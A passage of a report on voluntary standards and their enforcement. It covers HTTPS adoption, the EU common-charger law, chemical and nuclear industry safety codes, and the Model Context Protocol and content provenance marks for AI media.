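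Expense and inconvenience kept most sites from adopting HTTPS. A certificate commonly cost tens of dollars a year or more, and somebody had to install it by hand and remember to renew it. If it expired, visitors saw an alarming error page. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit backed by Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, began offering free certificates to the public. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves control of the site's name by, for example, posting a file that Let's Encrypt specifies, then installs the certificate and renews it every few months. By early 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for more than 200 million domain names.

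Let's Encrypt also had an installed-base problem, because existing browsers did not recognize it and would have rejected its certificates. IdenTrust, an older certificate issuer that browsers already trusted, solved this by vouching for Let's Encrypt. Sites could therefore use the free certificates without waiting for people to update their browsers.

Browser makers meanwhile put pressure on sites that still used HTTP. In January 2017 Chrome began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" in the address bar if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and Firefox introduced a similar warning that month. Chrome extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. The warnings were hard for a shop or bank to ignore because its customers saw them.

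Browsers also restricted new features to encrypted pages. From 2015 the main browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, only over encrypted connections, and they applied the same rule to the tools that let a page work offline. In 2016 Chrome stopped giving unencrypted pages a visitor's location, so a site that wanted to use it to show the nearest shop had to switch to HTTPS. These rules gave site owners a reason to adopt HTTPS even if they cared little about their visitors' privacy.

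The three changes overlapped too closely for anyone to say how much each contributed. About half the pages opened in Firefox were already encrypted by early 2017, before the warnings could have had much effect, though Google had announced its plans for them in September 2016. Revelations in 2013 about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency had also made large companies more eager to encrypt. Free certificates probably mattered most to small sites, which had the least money and technical help, while the warnings probably mattered most to businesses that had put off encrypting.

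In June 2015 the American government's budget office told agencies to use HTTPS on all public websites by the end of 2016, and most of their domains supported it soon after that date. The fairest comparison is with the 2012 deadline for IPv6, which likewise carried no fine and asked agencies only to add a standard to their public sites. Adding HTTPS protected an agency's visitors immediately, while adding IPv6 gave them a second way to reach pages they could already open.

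### Costs, converters and gatekeepers

| | IPv6 | HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | operators, hosts and companies, each for its own network | website owners, though the certificate is now free |
| Who gains | new and growing networks early, others mostly once they can drop IPv4 | a site's visitors, immediately |
| Converter | NAT, which makes it cheap to stay | automatic redirection, which makes it easy to move |
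| Gatekeeper | none that reaches every network | a few browser makers |

With HTTPS, the owner of a site paid for protection that mainly benefited its visitors. An owner who didn't care about visitors' privacy would have stayed on HTTP even if every other site had moved, so this was neither a coordination problem nor a social dilemma between sites. Free certificates reduced what owners had to pay, and browser warnings put those who stayed on HTTP at some disadvantage.

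The browser makers had a hold-out problem among themselves. A browser that blocked unencrypted pages in 2015 would have failed on most of the web, and its users could have switched to a rival within minutes. Google and Mozilla avoided this by warning users instead of blocking pages, starting with the few pages where the risk was plainest. By the time Chrome labelled every unencrypted page, most of the pages its users opened were encrypted. Chrome also accounted for more than half of web browsing, so website owners could not dismiss its warnings.

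Browser makers could not have done the same for IPv6. A connection needs IPv6 at both ends and along the route between them, so a warning would often have appeared because the user's own internet provider didn't support it. The user could not have fixed that, and the website's owner might already have set up IPv6 correctly.

A gatekeeper can still move the part of the transition it controls. Since June 2016, Apple has required every app submitted to its App Store to work on IPv6-only networks. Developers had to remove IPv4 addresses written into their programs, whether or not their customers had IPv6 yet. Mobile operators could then give iPhones only IPv6 addresses, with less fear that popular apps would stop working, and use a converter to reach websites that still had only IPv4.

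## Phone chargers in the European Union: from a voluntary agreement to a law

In 2009, Europeans who changed phones often had to change chargers too, because manufacturers used about 30 different kinds. The European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, tried to fix this with a voluntary agreement. The agreement removed nearly all the incompatible chargers, but not Apple's. In 2022, the EU passed a law.

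### The 2009 memorandum

The Commission asked phone makers to commit voluntarily "so as to avoid legislation", according to EUbusiness' *EU harmonisation of mobile phone chargers* (2009). Ten companies signed a memorandum in June 2009. The Register's *EU plays catch up on mobile single charger standard* (2009) lists them as Apple, LG, Motorola, NEC, Nokia, Qualcomm, RIM (the maker of the BlackBerry), Samsung, Sony Ericsson and Texas Instruments. The phone makers behind the agreement produced about 90% of the phones sold in the EU, according to an answer in Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2013).

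The agreement, the European Commission's *MoU regarding Harmonisation of a Charging Capability for Mobile Phones* (2009), describes a common power supply (the block that plugs into the wall) with a Micro-USB plug at the end of its cable. Each signatory promised that this power supply would charge its phones from 10% to 90% within six hours. The commitment covered only new models that could exchange data over USB, and it was to begin one year after the technical standard was ready. Standards bodies finished the standard at the end of 2010, so the commitment took effect at the end of 2011.

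The companies gave up little by signing. A maker could keep its own socket as long as it made an adaptor available, and it did not have to include the adaptor with the phone. It could sell phones that did not comply if new technology had made the memorandum outdated. It could also withdraw at any time with immediate effect. The memorandum was to end in December 2012, but two letters of intent extended it until 2014.

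Even so, the number of charger types fell from 30 to 3. The European Commission's internal note *Common charger* (2021) gives the final number as two, apparently because it counts Micro-USB and its successor, USB-C, as one type.

The memorandum may not be the only reason phone makers converged on Micro-USB. The Register pointed out that the industry had agreed on it 18 months earlier, and that China had called for it in December 2006, though without a timetable. Phone makers sell much the same models everywhere, so many of them would probably have converged without the Commission. Most had little to gain from a charger of their own, so a meeting was enough to reach agreement, as in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

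### The maker with its own connector

Apple signed the memorandum but never put a Micro-USB socket in the iPhone. In 2012 it introduced its own new connector, Lightning. By 2021 about 20% of smartphones sold in the EU had a proprietary connector, according to the *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) that the European Commission published with its proposal for a law.

Apple had good commercial reasons to keep Lightning. A proprietary cable could cost 2.6 times as much as an ordinary USB one. People who used proprietary cables had bought an average of 0.73 of them in two years, while the average across all brands was 0.51. Apple also earned royalties on other companies' Lightning accessories, although the Commission could not find out how much. Customers who owned these accessories had a reason to buy another iPhone. In Katz and Shapiro's model, large, well-regarded firms like Apple tend to oppose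 compatibility.

Nearly all of Apple's rivals had adopted the common connector and Apple still stayed out, so it was not facing a coordination problem. Phone makers were not in a social dilemma either, because Apple would probably have earned less if every company, including Apple, had used the same connector. Assurances that others will adopt a standard cannot persuade such a company to join, whether it makes phones or trains AI models. Apple's separate connector mainly burdened customers, so rivals had no reason to abandon Micro-USB in response.

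The adaptor was a converter, and it probably helped to secure Apple's signature. It also let Apple comply without ever changing the phone. When the Commission later considered requiring adaptors by law, only 25% of respondents to its public consultation said they would be satisfied with that. Adaptors are easy to lose, and making more of them would have added to waste.

### Why renewal failed

The Commission wanted a new agreement that would complete the move to a common charger. The industry responded in March 2018, nearly nine years after the first memorandum. In the *Memorandum of Understanding on the future common charging solution for smartphones* (2018), published by DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, the companies called the first agreement "highly effective" and proposed to move gradually to USB-C, a newer connector that can carry much more power.

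But the proposal allowed cables with a USB-C plug at one end and the maker's own plug at the other, so an iPhone with a Lightning socket would have complied without an adaptor. Phones that met the 2009 terms, including those with Micro-USB, could also stay on sale. The proposal covered only smartphones and did not address differences in charging speed.

The Commission had already found the early drafts unsatisfactory. Several members of the European Parliament complained that a voluntary approach gave "vetoes" to "strong market players". If every large manufacturer has to sign an agreement, its terms can be no stricter than the least willing manufacturer will accept.

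The threat of a law was also weaker than it looked. In 2014 the EU gave the Commission power to make rules on common chargers, but did not clearly authorise it to impose a particular connector. The Commission needed new legislation to do that. The European Parliament's *Common charger* recounts a decade of requests for such legislation.

By 2021 the Commission had given up on voluntary agreements. Its impact assessment concluded that the 2018 proposal would permit more kinds of charger than the 2009 agreement, with a weaker commitment, and that large companies would probably block anything better. The Commission also worried that letting Apple keep its own connector would encourage other makers to introduce theirs. Huawei and Oppo had already developed their own fast-charging protocols, the signals that set how much power the power supply sends to the phone. Their phones could charge more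 slowly with another company's power supply even when the plug fitted.

### The expected effects on waste and cost

Discarded and unused chargers made up about 11,000 tonnes of electronic waste a year. The average consumer owned three phone chargers and used two. Consumers spent about €2.4 billion a year on chargers sold separately from devices, according to a 2021 EUbusiness briefing on the proposal.

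The impact assessment compared several combinations of rules. The figures below cover phones, tablets, headphones and cameras. They are averaged over 2024 to 2030 and show the change from what the Commission expected without a law.

| Change per year | common connector only | common fast charging, labels, and sale without a charger | all of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| electronic waste | +280 tonnes | −1,048 tonnes | −980 tonnes |
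| greenhouse gas emissions | +25,000 tonnes | −179,000 tonnes | −184,000 tonnes |
| savings for consumers | €620 million | −€35 million | €246 million |
| turnover of manufacturers, distributors and retailers | −€440 million | +€273 million | +€105 million |

The Commission estimated that requiring a common connector would by itself slightly increase waste. People would buy fewer cables, but USB-C cables are about 22% heavier than Lightning cables and far heavier than Micro-USB cables. The estimate leaves out the Lightning accessories that people would eventually throw away, because the Commission could not work out how many there would be.

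The reduction in waste would come from selling devices without power supplies. The Commission expected many buyers to get one anyway, either with the phone or later. It estimated that for every 100 phones sold without a power supply, people would buy 39 more power supplies separately, so 61 fewer would be sold in total.

Those buyers would pay the retail price, which was 2.2 times the wholesale price, so consumers save much less under the full set of rules than with a common connector alone. Even the smaller saving depends on makers cutting the price of a phone by the cost of the missing power supply. If they did not, consumers could lose money overall.

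The Commission chose the full set. It added consumers' savings to companies' extra turnover to get a combined gain of €351 million a year. That sum is hard to interpret, since turnover is not profit and much of what consumers save is money that companies no longer receive. The environmental gain is easier to judge. The cut of 980 tonnes is a modest 4.4% of the expected waste from chargers.

Phone makers opposed the connector rule but would accept labels and a common charging protocol if there had to be a law. They also worried that if they sold phones without chargers, they would lose customers to rivals that still included them. In a survey, 82% of consumers said it was important to find a power supply in the box. Apple and Samsung, which together had about half the market, had begun to leave chargers out of some new models in late 2020. The Commission thought that other makers might keep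 including chargers, and that those that had dropped them might then bring them back.

### What the directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2022/2380* required member states to write its rules into national law by the end of 2023. The rules have applied since 28 December 2024 to phones, tablets, digital cameras, headphones, headsets, handheld game consoles, portable speakers, e-readers, keyboards, mice, portable navigation systems and earbuds. They have applied to laptops since 28 April 2026.

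Any of these devices that can charge by cable must have a USB-C socket. Those that charge at more than 15 watts, or above set limits on voltage or current, must also support USB Power Delivery, the common protocol for fast charging. Makers can add their own protocol as long as the common one still works fully. The Commission had estimated that adding USB Power Delivery would cost about €0.60 for each phone that lacked it.

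A seller that offers a device with a charger must also offer it without one. Labels must show whether the box contains a charger and how much power the device needs. National authorities can act against products that do not comply, so a maker can no longer keep its own connector by offering an adaptor or withdrawing from an agreement.

The law based its technical requirements on standards the industry had written and mostly adopted, much as some AI laws have since built on developers' voluntary safety practices. The Commission expected Micro-USB to disappear almost completely from new phones by 2024 even without a law. The Commission identified only one phone maker that would have to give up a proprietary connector.

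The Commission can change the list of devices and the technical requirements through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object within two months. It must consult national experts first. It can also extend the rules to wireless charging, which the directive does not yet regulate. The directive requires the Commission to report by 28 December 2025, and every five years after that, on whether to cover more devices.

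### Whether a fixed connector slows innovation

Manufacturers with proprietary connectors told the Commission that their connectors were lighter or thinner and that a compulsory standard would hamper innovation. The Commission replied that one Xiaomi phone with USB-C was 6.81 millimetres thick, while the 2020 iPhone SE, with Lightning, was 7.3 millimetres thick. It added that Apple was already using USB-C in newer tablets. This answers the complaint about thickness, but not the concern that a compulsory standard could hinder the development of better connectors.

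A company that invents a new connector can't just replace USB-C with it on phones sold in Europe. The company first has to persuade its competitors to make the connector a standard, and then persuade the Commission to adopt it. By then its rivals can use the connector too, so the company has less to gain from inventing it. According to the impact assessment, a compulsory connector could reduce innovation unless something offset the effect. If the EU had imposed a common connector in 2014, it would probably have chosen Micro-USB, and phone makers would have needed its permission to move to USB-C.

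The Commission mainly replied that companies already develop connectors together, through the USB Implementers Forum, and that delegated acts would keep the law up to date. The directive also leaves some room for experiment. It doesn't forbid a second socket, though few phones have space for one, and it lets makers compete on fast charging and wireless charging.

In 2023 the Commission used its new power to replace the 2021 editions of the USB standards with newer ones, which allow up to 240 watts instead of 100. So the procedure can keep up with improvements to USB-C. Replacing USB-C with a different connector would be much harder, because device makers would disagree about the replacement and people would already own many USB-C cables. The law probably does little harm to innovation as long as USB-C remains good enough, but it could do a lot if something much better came along.

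### Since the law

Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C in September 2023, ten months after the EU adopted the directive and fifteen months before the deadline. The law very probably determined the timing, because Apple had kept Lightning on the iPhone for eleven years, through one voluntary agreement and the proposal for another. Apple might eventually have switched without a law, as it had with its tablets and laptops.

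Apple made the change worldwide, so people outside the EU got the common connector too. The British government asked for views on adopting similar rules and received 104 substantive responses. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Common charger for electrical devices* (2024) reports that 35% of respondents thought regulation unnecessary because USB-C had already become the industry's default. In October 2026 the government decided not to introduce such rules in Great Britain for now. British consumers can still get most of the benefit, since manufacturers have little reason to design a different phone for them.

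Some manufacturers have gone further than the directive requires and sell devices only without chargers. Apple could offer European buyers both versions of the iPad, but it offers only the one without a charger, according to *The Reason Why European iPads Don't Come With A Charger* (Adorno, 2026). *EU-Richtlinie greift* (Bade, 2026) describes the same shift in laptops after the April deadline, with exceptions for gaming models. By August, many sellers had stopped including chargers with laptops altogether, according to *Laptop ohne Ladegerät* (News.at, 2026). The Commission had predicted that manufacturers would probably sell only one version.

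Including fewer chargers with devices should reduce waste, but only if people reuse the ones they have. The Commission must report by 28 December 2026 on how buyers and sellers have responded and how waste has changed. It may then propose banning the sale of devices together with chargers and cables.

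## Safety codes in the chemical and nuclear industries

A company that adopts a stricter safety code pays for training, inspections and better equipment, but much of the benefit goes to the people who live near its plants. Its rivals also benefit, because one company's accident can turn the public and the government against the whole industry. Switching to a common plug or gauge, by contrast, gives the company itself compatibility. American chemical makers and nuclear utilities each drew up safety codes after a notorious accident, but the two industries enforced them very differently.

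### Responsible Care and a shared reputation

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a statistical study of how the industry responded.

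When companies share a reputation, each has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a safety measure costs a company $1 million and spares the industry $5 million in lost goodwill, divided among companies according to their sales. A company with 1% of sales gets back only $50,000, so it does better not to pay, whatever the others do. The small companies are therefore in a social dilemma. A company with 25% of sales gets back $1.25 million and will pay even if nobody else does. King and Lenox thought DuPont had this much at stake.

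The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made it a condition of membership, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association's members, about 180 companies that made most of the industry's output, had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how much, so in principle a company could comply by slightly reducing a harmless kind of waste.

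Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it never expelled anyone for breaking the codes. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. Supporters expected embarrassment and shared advice to get companies to comply instead, and the association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press and help those that were behind.

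A code without inspections or penalties may attract companies with something to hide, because membership is worth most to them if outsiders cannot tell clean members from dirty ones. Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs in insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are the keenest to buy a policy. Members can adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts. Companies that never join can free ride, benefiting if the industry's reputation improves.

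### Whether members polluted less

American factories above a certain size must report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

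Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. But members were also larger and better known, so many of them had a reputation to protect. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms later rushed to join or that clean ones left.

The members did not improve faster than other firms. After 1990, non-members increased the rate at which they cut emissions by about 11 percentage points a year, and members by less than 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for each firm's permanent characteristics. That test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the question is only whether the code added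 to that decline. King and Lenox suggest the code may have helped most by drawing attention to the firms that had not joined.

Comparisons like these can understate the code's benefits. If firms join because they struggle to cut pollution and want advice, members will look worse than non-members even if the advice helps. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by finding factors that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. One was the situation of the firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey might give Dow a reason to join, but it should not directly change what Dow emits in Louisiana.

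They applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of reductions. Firms may have done less after joining because membership protected them from scrutiny.

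The size of this effect is uncertain. The method fails if a firm that develops a cleaner process at one plant then uses it at the others. In an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered fewer plants, pollution relative to plant size rose by 7% to 9% in some versions of the analysis and did not change significantly on average in the rest. Both studies support the conclusion that members did not pollute less than comparable firms, but the evidence that joining made them pollute more is weaker.

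Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership did reduce accidents, by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented. Companies probably followed the advice on preventing explosions, even though nobody enforced it, because an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

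### What outside certification changed

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original programme by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Members could no longer distinguish themselves by doing what the law already required. In 2002, the association announced that it would replace the codes with a single management system and require every member to hire independent auditors to certify it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King wrote that a federal report had credited research by him and Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme.

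The audits began in 2005. Every member had to complete them by the end of 2007 and then renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but they do not certify that its emissions are below any particular level.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Neither result rules out a small improvement.

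Certification appears to have worked better under ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certificate. The two most systematic studies of that standard that Vidovic and colleagues reviewed found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. But those plants had chosen to seek certification, while the chemical association required it of every member, including the reluctant ones.

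### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The president's commission on the accident called for strict government standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives.

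*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The commission was looking for a model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant, watching maintenance work and testing operators on a simulator. INPO then shared useful lessons with other plants without naming the site.

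INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, and keeps the grades from the public. At a yearly conference, its president shows the chief executives every site's grade in a private room. An executive whose site has a 4 must immediately explain it to the others. At dinner, INPO congratulates the sites with a 1 in front of everyone.

Poor grades also cost utilities money. The utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer can inspect the grades and charges less for sites that do well. No utility had ever left INPO. Membership is voluntary in law, but a utility that left would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

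The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a utility or shut down its plant. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less.

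### Peach Bottom

Problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, severely tested INPO's methods. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and warned the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met the company's two top executives privately in April 1986. In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 over errors by its operators, and in November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive. INPO's inspectors saw some improvement that autumn and improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

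Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented the newcomers. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. In the company's own investigation, witnesses alleged that nearly all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the preceding months. They also described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

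Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant's staff, but INPO and a panel of executives from other utilities blamed the company's management. In September 1987 INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group. The NRC later fined the company and some of its employees. In a letter to a state official, the NRC (1988) acknowledged that the company's fine was the largest ever for a utility.

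The oil spill commission presents this as the episode that established INPO's authority and says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. In his own chronology, Pate attributes the order to the reports of sleeping operators, and the NRC's chairman gave the same reason, along with management's failure to correct the behaviour. INPO had identified the underlying problems more than two years earlier, but its private warnings did not solve them. The insurer had been entitled to see INPO's evaluations since November 1984, but any pressure it applied was not enough either. The plant ran for about 15 months after it first received a 5, a grade that by 2010 was supposed to trigger a shutdown. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it.

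### How much of the improvement was INPO's

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1980. The figures below come from *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

| Median plant | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| unplanned automatic shutdowns in the year | 7.3 | 0 |
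| share of possible output the plant was able to produce | 62.7% | 91.1% |

By 2018, workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents were both about a seventh of their 1980s levels. According to Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025), the NRC put 85 of the country's 94 reactors in its highest performance category for 2024, and the other nine had only one or two problems of low safety significance.

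It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Researchers could compare chemical firms inside and outside Responsible Care, but almost every nuclear utility joined INPO, which left no comparison group. In the same decades, the NRC also stationed at least two inspectors at each site, required plants to report serious events immediately and published more information about their performance. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The trade association credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO.

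INPO's secrecy makes its contribution to safety harder to judge. A utility may be franker with inspectors who will not publish what it tells them, but outsiders cannot check whether the grades are fair. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, has argued that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and that relying on the industry's money may compromise it. INPO probably made plants safer, since it found real problems and had ways to press for repairs, but nobody knows by how much.

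### What separates the two programmes

| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | about 180 members in an industry of well over 1,000 firms | 26 utilities in 2010 |
| Inspection | self-assessment, then audits of management systems from 2005 | a team of about 20 at each site every two years |
| Sanctions | expulsion, never used | pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance |
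| Regulator in the background | enforces pollution and safety laws, but not the code | can shut a plant, and hears from INPO about serious problems |

The programmes differ in all these ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most, but what happened within each is more informative. The chemical association added outside inspection but no credible penalty, and researchers found no improvement. At Peach Bottom, INPO had expert inspectors and the attention of the chief executive, but the company replaced its management only after the NRC closed the plant. Both cases suggest that inspection achieves little when a company can safely ignore the findings, though penalties also depend on inspection to identify failings.

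King and Lenox similarly proposed that a voluntary code may need "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or independent certifiers, to impose penalties, because a trade association lacks both the legal freedom and the practical means to punish its own members.

The small number of utilities also helped, because 26 chief executives can meet in one room and remember who had the worst grade the year before. The oil spill commission wanted a similar body for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies were more numerous and varied, guarded their technology from each other and feared antitrust claims. It also insisted that the body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. Proposals to copy INPO for AI developers face some of the same obstacles, especially rivalry between the companies.

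INPO now faces that rivalry in its own industry. Start-ups designing new kinds of reactor are competing for investors and do not want to reveal their designs. According to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, INPO was preparing non-disclosure agreements in January 2026 so that it could talk to some of them, and had little contact with others, many of them makers of very small reactors. Some developers are seeking authorisation from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC under a pilot programme, and INPO had not yet decided its role in the programme.

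## Two technical AI standards: the Model Context Protocol and content provenance

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all backed two kinds of voluntary standard for AI. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets AI models use outside tools and data, and all three companies announced support for it within six months of its release. Content provenance standards specify how to mark images, video and sound so that people can find out where they came from. The three companies have publicly supported these standards for years but have only partly implemented them. Because the same companies are involved in both cases, differences between firms explain less of the difference in adoption than they would in a comparison of two industries.

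### The Model Context Protocol

To check a calendar or look up an order, a language model needs software that passes its request to another system and returns the answer. Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a tool or data source. Ten applications and 100 tools could need up to 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 110.

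In MCP, a program called a server gives access to a tool or a set of data, and a client inside the AI application connects to it. The client retrieves a list of what the server offers, the model chooses from it, and the server carries out the request. Anthropic released the protocol as open-source software on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) lists ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems. Customers could use these with Claude, Anthropic's model, straight away, so Anthropic would have benefited even if no rival had adopted the protocol.

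OpenAI followed four months later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 26 March 2025 that it would support MCP, starting with its toolkit for building agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Google had joined by 10 April, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025). Neowin quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling MCP "a good protocol" that was quickly becoming an open standard. On 19 May, Microsoft (2025) announced broad support for MCP across its products.

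Each of these companies benefited immediately from adopting MCP. OpenAI's customers could use servers that other developers had written for Claude, and those developers could now reach OpenAI's customers too. Microsoft sells both AI assistants and the business software they connect to, so it gained from both. Adopters could keep their existing connectors, and they had little installed base to abandon because few people had built much on any rival protocol. The network effect made MCP more valuable with each adopter, but joining was worthwhile even for a company that expected no others to follow. The companies therefore faced neither a coordination problem nor a social dilemma.

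OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic and could have promoted its own protocol. But in Farrell and Simcoe's model, firms hold out for the extra reward of winning, and that reward was small here because nobody earned royalties on the protocol and the companies made their money from the models and services that used it.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names OpenAI and the payments company Block as the other founders. Google and Microsoft were among the backers. According to The Stack, eight companies each paid $350,000 for top-tier membership, which gives them influence over the foundation's direction and budget. The transfer may reassure companies that Anthropic will not use the protocol to its own advantage,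 but it can't explain why the largest rivals adopted MCP, because they did so months earlier.

Use of MCP has grown very quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the main MCP software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of developers because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Requests are a better sign of real use, and *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many through MCP in August as in January. The foundation promotes the protocol, however, and it gives no absolute number, so the January level may have been low.

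### How provenance marks work

The most widely backed provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of work by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others. Its Content Credentials are records attached to a media file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes their central part, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved.

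When a camera or an image generator creates a file, its software computes a short digital fingerprint of the contents, puts it in the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. A viewer's software later recomputes the fingerprint. If the two match and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since the signing. The viewer's software also checks a certificate that identifies the key's owner, much as a browser does with HTTPS.

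A valid credential does not prove that a picture is true. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, and the camera would sign the result. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, adds that the fingerprint can leave out some parts of a file, so changes to those parts go undetected.

The credential also has to survive every step between the camera and the viewer. An editing program must record its changes and sign a new manifest, as must a news site that resizes the picture and a social media platform that compresses it. If any of them uses software that does not support the standard, the credential disappears or stops matching the file. Taking a screenshot also removes it. When the credential is missing, the viewer cannot distinguish the file from one that never had a credential.

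Watermarks are harder to lose. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels or a recording's sound in ways that people can't notice but a detector can. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the watermark survives common edits such as cropping and compression. But a watermark is useful only to people who have a detector for it. Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) points out that when the detector finds nothing, this does not show that a person made the file, since most AI companies use other marks or none.

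### What tests of the marks found

The first requirement is that generators add marks. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that 38% had adequate watermarking.

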